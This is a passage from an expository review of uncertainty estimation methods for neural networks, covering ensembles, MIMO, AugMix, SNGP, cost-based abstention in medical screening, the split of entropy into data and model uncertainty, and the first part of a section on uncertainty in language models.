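$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\4&3\end{pmatrix} \circ \begin{pmatrix}1\\0.5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\4&3\end{pmatrix} \circ \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\0.5&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&3\end{pmatrix}$$

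A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so four separate networks need four million for that layer. BatchEnsemble needs one shared million plus 2,000 numbers for each of the four members, or 1,008,000 in total, an increase of 0.8% over a single network. The increase is larger in narrow layers, reaching 8% with 100 inputs and 100 outputs. Wen and colleagues report an increase of about 10% for a whole 32-layer ResNet.

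The program can get the same result without building the four matrices by multiplying the layer's inputs by $r_i$, applying $W$, and multiplying the outputs by $s_i$. It can therefore put four copies of each picture in one batch and process all the members together. During training, each member trains on only part of each batch, so Wen and colleagues used 50% more iterations than for a single network.

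On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 78.3% for a single network to 80.3% with BatchEnsemble and 81.0% with four separate networks. BatchEnsemble's gain on CIFAR-10 was smaller, from 95.3% to 95.9%. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference to the amount of training data. BatchEnsemble's members disagreed about as much as separate networks when training examples were scarce, and CIFAR-100 has only 500 per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10. This is plausible, because the members differ only in how they scale the rows and columns of a shared matrix, and a large training set further limits how much they can differ.

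### MIMO

Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues (2020), in *Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction*, share even more. Their multi-input multi-output (MIMO) network takes several pictures at once and gives a separate prediction for each. With three members, it works like this:

1. In training, the network receives three unrelated pictures, say a cat, a ship and a frog. Its first output must name the first picture, its second output the second, and its third output the third.
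2. The training loss is the sum of the NLL for the three predictions.
3. In use, the network receives the same picture three times and averages the three outputs.

The ship and the frog contain no information about the label of the first picture, so the first output is most accurate when it doesn't depend on them. Training therefore splits the network into three largely separate subnetworks. Havasi and colleagues checked this by changing one input at a time and recording which hidden units reacted. Almost every unit responded to only one input. The subnetworks also disagreed as often as separately trained networks do. When three outputs shared a single input picture, their predictions were nearly identical.

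Only the first and last layers change, which adds about 0.03% to the weights and 0.01% to the computation. Training takes much more computation, about as much as for an ensemble, because each batch contains repeated examples. The network must also have spare capacity. On CIFAR-10 the best results came with two to four subnetworks, but a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had too little capacity even for two independent ones. Havasi and colleagues addressed this by giving both inputs the same picture 60% of the time, so that the subnetworks could share some features.

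### How close they come to an ensemble

Havasi and colleagues compared both methods with ordinary ensembles on corrupted pictures. They also tested a "thin" ensemble of four networks, each with half the usual number of filters, which together are about as large as one normal network. Prediction time is in milliseconds per CIFAR-10 picture.

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy, corrupted | CIFAR-10 ECE, corrupted | ImageNet accuracy, corrupted | ImageNet ECE, corrupted | Prediction time |
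|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 76.1% | 0.153 | 40.5% | 0.105 | 0.63 |
| BatchEnsemble, 4 members | 77.5% | 0.129 | 41.8% | 0.110 | 2.55 |
| MIMO, 3 members (2 on ImageNet) | 76.6% | 0.112 | 43.3% | 0.106 | 0.64 |
| Thin ensemble, 4 networks | 77.2% | 0.089 | – | – | 0.82 |
| Ensemble, 4 networks | 77.9% | 0.087 | 42.1% | 0.051 | 2.54 |

On CIFAR-10, both methods improved calibration, but less than the ensemble did. On ImageNet, they improved accuracy but not calibration, while the ensemble halved the ECE. Havasi and colleagues' table shows no calibration gain over the plain network on corrupted photographs, although their abstract claims a significant improvement in calibration error on ImageNet and its shifted versions. On ImageNet-V2, the newly collected test set, MIMO's ECE was slightly worse than the plain network's, at 0.084 against 0.074. The repeated inputs may be part of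 the reason, since they make the two subnetworks more alike, so averaging them has less effect.

The thin ensemble's results cast doubt on Tran and colleagues' claim, on a tutorial slide, that BatchEnsemble is "consistently the best performing method given # parameters". Four thin networks with roughly as many parameters in total as BatchEnsemble were much better calibrated on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures and only 0.3 percentage points less accurate. On corrupted CIFAR-100 pictures, their ECE was 0.111, compared with 0.191 for BatchEnsemble, 0.129 for MIMO and 0.138 for the full-sized ensemble.

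Wen and colleagues report that BatchEnsemble makes predictions three times as fast as an ordinary ensemble. This speedup depends on hardware with enough spare capacity to process the extra copies in parallel. In the test by Havasi and colleagues, BatchEnsemble took as long as four separate networks, so its only advantage there was using less memory.

### AugMix

Data augmentation builds in the assumption that certain changes to a picture should not change its label. The difficulty is that networks trained on one kind of distortion tend to memorise it and still fail on others. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, therefore mix many random distortions:

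1. Apply one to three random operations to a training picture, such as a rotation or a reduction in the number of colour levels.
2. Do this three times and average the three altered pictures with random weights.
3. Blend the average with the original picture in a random proportion, so that the result stays recognisable.
4. Repeat the whole process to get a second mixed version.
5. Train the network to label the original correctly and to give all three versions similar predictions.

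The last step adds a penalty to the usual loss. If $\bar{p}$ is the average of the three predictive distributions, the penalty is proportional to

$$\text{JS} = \tfrac{1}{3}\big[\text{KL}(p_{\text{orig}}, \bar{p}) + \text{KL}(p_{\text{mix1}}, \bar{p}) + \text{KL}(p_{\text{mix2}}, \bar{p})\big],$$

where KL is the divergence used in variational inference. If the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for the original but 0.8 and 0.4 for the mixed versions, JS is 0.11. It is zero when all three predictions agree.

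The operations must preserve the label. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that swapping a bird's colours can make it look like a different species. They also left out noise, blur, and changes to contrast and brightness, so that the corruptions in the test sets would be new to the network.

AugMix cut the error rate on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures from 29.0% to 12.5%, averaged over four network designs. Hendrycks and colleagues measured calibration by the root-mean-square gap between confidence and accuracy, which gives large gaps more weight than ECE does. This gap fell from 23.0% to 8.5% on corrupted pictures and from 5.7% to 3.6% on clean ones. On ImageNet, AugMix cut the clean error of a ResNet-50 from 23.9% to 22.4%. The network's average error on corrupted photographs, relative to that of the older network AlexNet, fell from 80.6% to 68.4%.

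Much of the improvement in calibration on CIFAR-10 probably comes from accuracy. An overconfident network is better calibrated if it makes fewer mistakes at the same confidence, and here the error rate and the calibration error fell by similar amounts. Accuracy can't be the whole explanation, though, because on ImageNet-C the error rate still rose with the strength of the corruption while the calibration error stayed almost steady, so confidence must have fallen too. Hendrycks and colleagues removed parts of AugMix one at a time and found that the random operations reduced the error rate most, while the mixing and the consistency penalty each reduced it further. They didn't report the effect on calibration, so it remains unclear which of these parts improves it.

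Mixup, which trains on blends of two different pictures, also halved the calibration error on corrupted pictures, to 11.4%, but raised it on clean ones from 5.7% to 13.9%. This suggests it made the networks less confident about everything. AugMix lowered the error on both clean and corrupted pictures.

### SNGP

AugMix teaches a network to ignore harmless changes to a picture, but the network should still become less certain when shown a picture of a new class. In *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) want uncertainty to grow with an input's distance from the training data, rather than being high only near the boundary between classes.

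They start from a worst-case argument. Nobody knows the correct labels for inputs outside the training domain, so the safest prediction there gives every class the same probability. For an input that may or may not belong to the domain, the best prediction under the Brier score or NLL is a mixture:

$$p(y \mid x) = P(\text{inside})\,p_{\text{inside}}(y \mid x) + P(\text{outside})\,\frac{1}{K}$$

Suppose the cat-and-dog network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9, but there is only an even chance that the picture resembles its training data. The mixture gives $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.7$. For a picture that certainly doesn't resemble the training data, it gives 0.5. The formula doesn't provide a way to find the chance of resemblance, so the network needs a way to measure how far a picture is from its training data.

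Their method, the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP), makes two changes to an ordinary network. The first keeps the hidden layers from discarding distances. A network that only has to separate cats from dogs may give a bird the same internal features as a cat, and no output layer could then tell them apart. Each block of a ResNet adds a correction to its input, $h(x) = x + g(x)$. If $g$ changes by at most $\alpha$ times as much as its input does, with $\alpha$ below 1, then after $B$ blocks

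$$(1-\alpha)^B\,\|x - x'\| \;\le\; \|h(x) - h(x')\| \;\le\; (1+\alpha)^B\,\|x - x'\|.$$

Two different inputs therefore can't end up with the same features. To enforce the limit, spectral normalisation estimates the largest factor by which each weight matrix can stretch a vector. If this factor is 2 and the limit is 0.9, the method multiplies the matrix by 0.45.

The mathematical guarantee is weak for deep networks. With ten blocks and $\alpha = 0.1$, distances can shrink to 35% of their original size or grow to 2.6 times it. With $\alpha = 0.5$, they can shrink to 0.1% or grow 58-fold. Users also tune $\alpha$, and above 1 the lower bound disappears. The formula also assumes a meaningful distance between inputs, but pixel differences are a poor measure of whether two pictures show the same thing. Experiments are therefore needed to check whether the features keep useful distances.

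The other change replaces the output layer with a Gaussian process. The closer the features of two pictures are, the more correlated their scores, with a correlation of $\exp(-d^2/2)$ at distance $d$. With a single noise-free training example, the variance of a new score at distance $d$ from it is $1 - \exp(-d^2)$. This is zero at the example, 0.22 at a distance of 0.5, 0.63 at 1 and 0.98 at 2. Far from all the training examples, the average scores also return to zero, so the classes become equally probable. An exact Gaussian process is too slow for large datasets, so Liu and colleagues approximate it with 1,024 random cosine features. They apply the Laplace approximation to that layer alone.

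They tested each change separately on CIFAR-10, with ten networks in the ensemble:

| Method | Accuracy, corrupted | ECE, corrupted | Prediction time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 72.9% | 0.153 | 3.9 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 72.5% | 0.178 | 5.2 |
| Gaussian-process layer only | 71.7% | 0.175 | 5.6 |
| SNGP | 74.6% | 0.090 | 6.3 |
| Ensemble | 77.9% | 0.087 | 38.1 |

Either change alone made calibration on corrupted pictures worse, but the two together nearly matched the ensemble. This is good evidence that a network needs both. However, SNGP brought only about a third of the ensemble's gain in accuracy. The plain network was about three percentage points less accurate on corrupted pictures than the one in the MIMO paper, so the results in the two tables are not directly comparable.

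*A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), a follow-up to SNGP, treats distance from the training data and distance from the class boundary as equally important. This correction is sensible because an ambiguous grey shape on a sofa may be close to many training pictures and should still get an uncertain label.

### Whether scale makes these methods unnecessary

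Tran and colleagues end with the open challenge of scale, asking how to get good uncertainty estimates from models with billions or trillions of parameters and what priors contribute as training data become larger and more varied. A possible answer is that large pretrained models are well calibrated without special methods.

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) gives some support for this. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, including Dustin Tran, tested 180 image models from 16 families. The best recent ones, such as vision transformers, were both accurate and well calibrated, and their calibration got worse more slowly on corrupted photographs. For some families it declined so slowly that the team considers the loss of accuracy the bigger practical problem. Larger models in a family tended to be slightly worse calibrated on ordinary photographs but better calibrated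 under shift.

A larger network is not always better calibrated. In the MIMO experiments, Havasi and colleagues also doubled the number of filters in their plain ResNet-50. This raised its accuracy on corrupted ImageNet photographs from 40.5% to 45.0%, but it also raised its ECE from 0.105 to 0.150. Unlike many of the models in the 2021 study, that network was not pretrained on a larger dataset, which might explain the difference.

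But Minderer and colleagues found no consistent effect of pretraining data on calibration. They compared ResNets pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million pictures. After temperature scaling, the smaller design's ECE on ordinary ImageNet photographs was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 respectively. More data and longer pretraining both made the models more accurate, but longer pretraining also made them worse calibrated. Minderer and colleagues therefore suspect that the architecture matters most, particularly whether it uses convolutions, which process small neighbouring patches of a picture.

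Hekler and colleagues later suggested the opposite, that pretraining on similar photographs explains the advantage of newer networks. One of their newer networks, ConvNeXt, uses convolutions, which counts against a simple architectural explanation. The pretraining comparison by Minderer and colleagues used ordinary test photographs and a single family of models, so it does not rule out a benefit of pretraining under shift.

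The evidence that pretraining helps is stronger for inputs from new classes. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) tested whether models trained on CIFAR-100 could recognise CIFAR-10 images as unfamiliar. A vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a collection with about 21,000 categories, raised the AUROC from the previous best of 85% to 96%. With one example image from each unfamiliar class, the AUROC reached 98.7%.

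These classes were new to the final classifier but not to the pretrained network, because ImageNet-21k includes everyday animals and vehicles like those in CIFAR-10. A kind of object new to both could be harder to recognise. On DNA sequences from unknown bacteria, pretraining raised the AUROC from 66% to 77%, which would still leave many errors. These scores don't measure calibration.

The tutorial's three presenters returned to the question in *Plex* (Tran, Liu and colleagues, 2022), written with a larger group that included Yarin Gal. They extended a pretrained vision transformer and T5, a pretrained language model, using up to a billion parameters and four billion training examples. They call a model reliable if it represents its own uncertainty, generalises to shifted data, and adapts to new data from few examples. They tested reliability with ten types of task on 40 datasets. For a classifier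 of dog breeds, the shifts would include drawings of dogs, a test set with only terriers, and a coyote, which belongs to none of the classes.

The same model had to do all these tasks without being adjusted for each one. This is a harder and more useful test than ECE on ImageNet-C, since a method can improve one measure while making another worse. The Plex paper reports large improvements on many of the tasks over the previous best results, most of which came from models specialised for a single task. But these improvements can't show that the extensions were necessary, because a large pretrained model might have beaten the previous results without them. A fair test compares the same pretrained model with and without the extensions.

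Some later experiments come closer to that comparison. Seligmann and colleagues found that ensembles still improved the calibration of fine-tuned image networks. In the 2026 satellite study, a Gaussian process on top of large pretrained models reduced overconfidence under heavy cloud more than ensembles of small classifiers did. This result independently supports one of SNGP's two parts, the Gaussian process layer.

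Pretraining has therefore made the special methods less necessary for photographs like those on the web, where some of the newest networks are already underconfident. There is much more reason to use them for medical scans or satellite images. A team with such data could start with AugMix if it can identify image changes that leave the label intact, and with a Gaussian-process output layer if it lacks the compute for several networks.

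## Using uncertainty to abstain, defer or flag unfamiliar inputs

A hospital can use a network's uncertainty to decide which patients a doctor should see. Tran and colleagues give the example of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that a network can detect in photographs of the retina. In their flowchart, the clinic accepts the network's label when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise passes the case to a person. Declining to predict in this way is called abstention.

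### Setting the threshold from the costs

The slides give each kind of error a cost. Calling an ill patient healthy costs 10, calling a healthy patient ill costs 1, and a correct label costs nothing. If $p$ is the probability of disease, the expected costs of the two labels are

$$\text{cost of "healthy"} = 10p, \qquad \text{cost of "diseased"} = 1 - p.$$

The label "diseased" has the lower expected loss when $p$ is above 1/11, or about 0.09. A patient with a probability of 0.2 is probably healthy, but picking the more probable label would be a mistake because "healthy" has an expected loss of 2, compared with 0.8 for "diseased".

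The slides don't include a cost for referral. Suppose it is 0.5, and that the doctor is always right:

| Probability of disease | Cost of "healthy" | Cost of "diseased" | Cost of referral | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.5 | Healthy |
| 0.08 | 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.5 | Refer |
| 0.30 | 3.0 | 0.70 | 0.5 | Refer |
| 0.60 | 6.0 | 0.40 | 0.5 | Diseased |

Referral has the lowest expected loss when $p$ is between 0.05, where $10p = 0.5$, and 0.5, where $1 - p = 0.5$. If the doctor missed 5% of the ill patients, the expected loss from referral would be $0.5 + 0.5p$, and the range would shrink to between 0.053 and 0.33.

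The flowchart's single confidence threshold can't reproduce this rule. The patient at 0.08 gets the label "healthy" with confidence 0.92, and the patient at 0.60 gets "diseased" with confidence 0.60. Any threshold that refers the first patient also refers the second, who doesn't need a referral. With unequal costs, the clinic needs two thresholds on the probability of disease.

These thresholds are correct only if the probabilities are calibrated. Suppose the clinic buys a new camera, and the network gives each of 1,000 patients a 0.03 probability of illness. That implies 30 are ill, but 120 are. All 1,000 fall below the 0.05 threshold, so none sees a doctor. The clinic expects a cost of 300 but incurs 1,200, while referring everyone would have cost 500. The number of referrals doesn't rise, so nothing alerts the staff.

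### Accuracy and coverage

A clinic can also fix the number of referrals, for example by sending a doctor the 10% of patients the network is least certain about. This rule depends only on how the network ranks patients by uncertainty. In his 2019 lecture, Gal evaluates it with an accuracy-versus-coverage curve, which plots accuracy against the percentage of patients the network labels rather than refers. At 10% coverage, for example, the network labels only the tenth of patients it is most certain about.

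Suppose two networks each label ten patients and make three errors. After sorting the patients from most to least confident, the first network's errors are in positions 7, 9 and 10, and the second's are in positions 2, 5 and 8:

| Coverage | Accuracy, first network | Accuracy, second network |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 70% |
| 80% | 88% | 63% |
| 60% | 100% | 67% |
| 40% | 100% | 75% |
| 20% | 100% | 50% |

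Abstention helps the first network a great deal but barely helps the second. With two classes, temperature scaling can't change either curve because it keeps the patients in the same order, but it can change which patients fall between fixed probability thresholds.

Gal also describes a test for a clinic with set requirements, such as finding 70% of the ill patients while giving at most 10% of the healthy ones a false alarm. He removes the most uncertain tenth of the patients and checks whether the trade-off between these rates improves for the rest. If it does, the uncertainty identifies patients the network gets wrong. Tran and colleagues add that evaluations should examine accuracy and uncertainty across patient subgroups, since the network can make many confident errors in one group even when the overall curve is good.

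In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested nineteen methods on tasks of this kind, measuring how often a wrong prediction had a higher uncertainty than a correct one. On ImageNet, most methods, including deep ensembles and dropout, scored within 0.014 of an ordinary network. Temperature scaling greatly improved calibration but not this score. Two methods that learn a distribution over the class probabilities scored considerably higher, but they were less accurate, so they did worse on the area under the accuracy-versus-coverage curve. For choosing which ordinary ImageNet pictures to refer, a single network's confidence was therefore about as useful as the output of methods that need more computation.

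The ranking also stayed reliable on corrupted ImageNet pictures. At the strongest corruption, accuracy fell below 25%, but the networks still separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well as before. On CIFAR-10, the ranking got worse as accuracy fell. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's much more varied training pictures may explain the difference. If so, a clinic that trains on a small dataset might also find that the ranking gets worse on corrupted pictures.

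The accepted answers can become less accurate even if the ranking is stable. Suppose a threshold accepts 80% of the correct predictions and 20% of the wrong ones. If the network is right 78.5% of the time, as the ordinary network was on clean ImageNet pictures, 94% of the accepted answers are correct. If its accuracy falls to 25% and the threshold still accepts the same shares of correct and wrong predictions, only 57% of the accepted answers are correct.

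### Splitting the entropy

A patient's photograph may be ambiguous, or it may be unlike anything in the training data. The courses try to tell these cases apart by comparing the predictions of several networks, either from an ensemble or sampled from a posterior. For one prediction, the entropy in bits is

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k.$$

With two classes, it is 1 bit for a 50/50 prediction and 0 for a certain one. Let $\bar{p}$ be the average of the $M$ networks' predictions. Its entropy splits into two parts:

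$$\underbrace{H(\bar{p})}_{\text{total uncertainty}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{data uncertainty}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{model uncertainty}}$$

The last term, $I$, is the mutual information between the label and the choice of network. It measures how much the correct label would reveal, on average, about which network is right. In practice, a program computes the total entropy and subtracts the networks' average entropy:

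| Probabilities of disease from two networks | Total | Data | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| 0.95 and 0.15 | 0.99 bits | 0.45 bits | 0.54 bits |

In the first row, every network predicts about 0.5, indicating that the photograph is ambiguous. In the second, the networks make confident predictions that contradict each other. Both rows average 0.5, so a program that keeps only the average can't distinguish them.

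Bursuc matches the parts to different uses. He recommends model uncertainty for choosing new training data and dealing with shift, data uncertainty for deciding when to fall back on another sensor or a person, and total uncertainty for detecting failures. Gal prefers total uncertainty for referring patients, because mutual information would leave the ambiguous ones with the network. (His slide calls this measure "expected entropy", but his reasoning fits the total.)

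Gal's advice suits the eye clinic better, since a doctor may recognise a kind of photograph that is new to the network and can also examine the patient when a photograph is ambiguous. But referral may help little if the doctor has only the same ambiguous photograph.

Model uncertainty is more useful in active learning, where a program chooses which unlabelled pictures an expert should label next, because another label for a picture that experts disagree about teaches the network little. Gal demonstrates this method on handwritten digits with 1,000 labelled images instead of 60,000, and on skin-cancer diagnosis with 300.

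Some decisions don't require separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), a widely cited introduction by Hüllermeier and Waegeman, points out that the source of the uncertainty may be irrelevant to an agent that must decide. In the cost example, if an ambiguous photograph and an unfamiliar one have the same probability of disease, the expected cost of each label is the same for both photographs.

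### Whether the split measures what it claims to

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, accept the algebra but argue that its terms don't measure what their names suggest. They object most strongly to mutual information, which they say measures conflict between models rather than ignorance.

Their example is a learner that has no information about a patient, so every probability of disease from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. Its model uncertainty should be as high as possible, but the formula gives only 0.28 bits and counts the other 0.72 bits as data uncertainty. The formula gives the maximum of 1 bit to the learner in the second row of the table above, even though that learner has much more information, having ruled out every possibility except "certainly ill" and "certainly healthy".

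They also question whether data and model uncertainty should add up to total uncertainty. A model that has learned nothing should have maximum total uncertainty and maximum model uncertainty. If both maximums are 1 bit, data uncertainty must be zero, even when the labels are noisy. The networks can only estimate the noise from what they have learned, so the estimate is unreliable when they have learned little.

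Wimmer and colleagues looked for these problems in ensembles of ten networks and in Laplace approximations. They first trained both on growing shares of two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and the MNIST digits. Label noise doesn't change as the training set grows, but the estimated data uncertainty started high and fell in three of the four combinations of method and dataset. They then trained networks to tell tall rectangles from wide ones and showed them irregular polygons, a new class. Uncertainty rose with both methods, as it should. Almost all of the increase was in model uncertainty for the Laplace approximation, while the ensemble's increase was split between model and data uncertainty.

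Some of this inconsistency may come from the approximations, and Wimmer and colleagues found that the choice of method affected the results considerably. The example of the ignorant learner involves no approximation, so it is harder to dismiss.

Mutual information is a sensible measure in that example if it is used for active learning. The course lecture *Bayesian Neural Networks & Uncertainty* introduces it as the expected information gain from a label. If a learner is undecided between two certain predictions, a single label shows which is right, but if it is considering many probabilities, one label reveals little about which is right. The values of 1 and 0.28 bits correctly measure how much one more label would teach each learner. They don't measure how much each has left to learn, which is closer to what "model uncertainty" suggests.

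Other researchers have kept the measures while acknowledging the criticism. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) says entropy has appealing theoretical properties and an intuitive meaning, but notes that Wimmer and colleagues have challenged its use for this purpose. The argument about definitions continues in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024), by Freddie Bickford Smith, Tom Rainforth and others, and in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026), whose title contradicts the definition most of the courses teach.

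### The two parts rise and fall together

Mucsányi and colleagues found very few pictures with high data uncertainty and low model uncertainty, or the reverse. Both kinds would exist if the split worked as taught. They applied the entropy formula to twelve methods on ImageNet and ranked the pictures by each type of uncertainty. The correlation between the two rankings was at least 0.78 for every method, where 1 means an identical order. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve.

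Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous pictures are rarer in ImageNet, so the networks have seen fewer of them. To estimate how much, Mucsányi and colleagues compared model uncertainty with disagreement between human annotators. They put the unavoidable correlation at 0.45 or less and attributed the rest to the formula.

Using a different method for each part of the uncertainty separated the parts much better. The correlation was only 0.15 between the ordinary network's uncertainty and a Mahalanobis score, which measures how far the network's internal features for a picture are from those of the training classes. But a low correlation doesn't mean that either estimate is accurate. For almost all methods, the correlation with annotators' disagreement was between 0.37 and 0.46.

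The strongest objection to these results is that Mucsányi and colleagues tested networks fully trained on large datasets, where there may be little model uncertainty left to separate. They acknowledge that small training sets could give a different result and cite follow-up work that deliberately reduced the training data. Bursuc's warning that real data mix the two kinds of uncertainty is well supported, but the evidence doesn't rule out usefully separating them in a hospital with a few hundred scans.

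### Recognising new classes

Tran and colleagues teach two scores for detecting images from new classes, the maximum confidence and the entropy of the predictive distribution. The scores rank images identically when there are two classes, but they can disagree when there are three. For example, the prediction (0.5, 0.5, 0) is more uncertain than (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) by maximum confidence, but less uncertain by entropy, at 1 bit against 1.37.

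Researchers usually score such detectors by AUROC, as Izmailov and colleagues did for HMC. Suppose three known pictures have confidences of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.60, and two new ones have 0.95 and 0.50. The known picture has the higher confidence in four of the six pairs of one known and one new picture, so the AUROC is 0.67.

This score doesn't depend on how common new classes are, which makes it easy to compare across tests but a poor guide to the number of false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 photographs belong to new classes, and a detector flags 8 of those and 10% of the other 990. Of its 107 flags, 99 are false.

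Results also depend on what the test counts as out-of-distribution. Mucsányi and colleagues used ImageNet pictures with the second level of corruption, which still show known classes. The ordinary network labelled more than half of them correctly, so a detector that flags them all would score perfectly while rejecting many correct answers. The Mahalanobis method did best, but it had trained on this level of corruption, and its advantage disappeared at the next level.

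*Bayesian Neural Networks & Uncertainty* teaches a related method, deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU). DDU fits a Gaussian to the network's internal features for each class and flags images whose features fall where training examples are rare. It uses the entropy of the network's ordinary output to measure data uncertainty. It needs only one network and one forward pass. In the test by Mucsányi and colleagues, DDU was the worst of the methods tested at separating clean images from corrupted ones, with an AUROC of 0.675. This doesn't show that it would fail to detect new classes, which is a different problem.

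The lecture warns against equating detection with model uncertainty. A detector should flag anything that doesn't belong, while active learning looks for unfamiliar pictures the network could learn from. According to the lecture, DDU works for active learning because its experiments contained no pictures very far from the training data.

### The wrong question

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object to the whole approach of detecting new classes with a network trained to classify the old ones. Wilson, who gave the ICML tutorial, is a co-author.

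They argue that detectors based on uncertainty can flag a picture because it is difficult rather than unfamiliar. In the cat-and-dog example, the network is uncertain about a blurry grey shape on a sofa that may well be a cat, but it may confidently classify a wolf, which is a new class, as a dog. If its confidence is higher for the wolf than for the grey shape, every threshold that flags the wolf also flags the shape. Detectors based on features use distance as a measure of unfamiliarity, but a dog in a strange pose can have unusual features and a wolf can have typical ones.

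Li and colleagues conclude that some of the resulting errors are irreducible. They report that the underlying problem remains even with larger models, more data, better estimates of model uncertainty or training on examples of unfamiliar pictures. Model uncertainty doesn't help with the wolf, for example, if every network in an ensemble relies on features that wolves share with dogs. Instead of classifying an input, some models estimate how common it is without using labels, but Li and colleagues find fundamental limitations in those too.

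Their argument is compatible with good scores on particular tests. A detector can work well when the classifier happens to be uncertain about the new classes or to place them far from the known ones, as the Mahalanobis method did with house numbers in the experiments by Izmailov and colleagues. A good score doesn't establish that the same will hold for other new classes.

The objection matters less when the aim is to avoid errors, since a patient whose diagnosis is ambiguous should see a doctor whether or not the photograph is unfamiliar, but it matters more for confident mistakes. For example, if a patient has a different eye disease that leaves no signs of diabetic retinopathy, the network may correctly find no retinopathy, with high confidence and with features typical of a healthy eye. The clinic will then send the patient home if it takes that result to mean the eye is healthy.

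## Teaching uncertainty for language models

The eye clinic's network chooses between two labels and gives each a probability. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives a probability to every token that could come next, but none of these is the probability that the finished answer is true.

### What changes when the output is text

Suppose a language model is asked for the capital of Australia and gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.45, "It's Canberra" 0.25, "The capital is Canberra" 0.10 and "Sydney" 0.20. The three wordings of the answer Canberra have a total probability of 0.80, but the most probable wording has only 0.45. A classifier has one label for each class, so it doesn't divide probability between wordings.

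Longer answers take many steps, and an early mistake affects what follows. If a calculation has ten steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole calculation is right only about 60% of the time.

Users also often can't tell whether a question falls outside a language model's training distribution. The tests in earlier sections compare known training pictures with altered or unfamiliar ones, but users of a language model rarely know what text it learned from, and there is far too much of it to check. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. The question may be rare in the training text, and some models may get it wrong.

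*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (Shelmanov, Panov and colleagues, 2025) began with why methods for classifiers might fall short for text. The tutorial drew more than 300 participants at ACL, a conference on language processing, according to ACL's *AAAI 2026 Tutorial* announcement. Shelmanov, Panov and colleagues (2026) repeated it at AAAI, a general AI conference, with a section on reasoning and agents. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and Da, 2025) and *Uncertainty Quantification and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2025) were both organised by the source of the uncertainty.

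| Tutorial or course | Date | Syllabus |
|---|---|---|
| ACL, Vienna | 27 July 2025 | Theory; estimates from a model's internals or from its text alone; calibration; detecting false answers |
| KDD, Toronto | 3 August 2025 | Uncertainty in the input, reasoning, parameters and prediction; computing costs |
| ICDM, Washington | 13 November 2025 | Theory; tasks, datasets and evaluation; the same four sources of uncertainty |
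| AAAI, Singapore | 20 January 2026 | Token-based, sampling-based and stated estimates; internal signals; calibration; models that also read images; benchmarks; agents |
| MIT 6.S976, guest topic in a cryptography course | 5 March 2026 | Why models produce false answers, and how scoring could discourage them |

Students in the MIT course 6.S986, *Uncertainty Quantification with AI*, present papers they choose from a recommended list or propose themselves, so much of the content follows current research. In most of these outlines, hallucination, in which a language model makes plausible but false statements, has replaced distribution shift as the main reason to study uncertainty.

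### Four ways to estimate uncertainty

**Token probabilities.** The simplest confidence estimate is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. This penalises long answers, since twenty tokens with a probability of 0.95 each give a product of only 0.36. Averaging removes the penalty but can hide a low probability for an important token. If nine tokens have a probability of 0.99 and the tenth, a date, has 0.2, the geometric average is still 0.84. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, the abstract for a 2026 tutorial at ECIR, describes text as a series of dependent predictions that vary in importance.

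Token probabilities also require access to the model's internals. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five models through a cloud service that did not return these probabilities, although the models' weights are public.

A user can get a model's stated confidence by asking for a number, such as "90% sure", or by looking for words such as "probably" in its answer. *Revisiting uncertainty estimation and calibration of large language models*, a study of 80 models, treats numbers and words as separate estimates. Both methods work with any chatbot and need only one answer. But a stated 90% is generated text, and it may not match the token probabilities or the model's accuracy. *I-CALM* (2026) cites earlier comparisons that found both agreement and gaps between stated and token-based confidence.

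**Agreement between samples.** The user can instead ask the same question several times with random sampling and count how often the answers match. Kalai and colleagues asked a model for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses the term "confabulation" for answers like these, which a model gives without enough knowledge and can change between attempts.

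**Semantic entropy.** This estimate measures how widely the sampled answers spread across different meanings:

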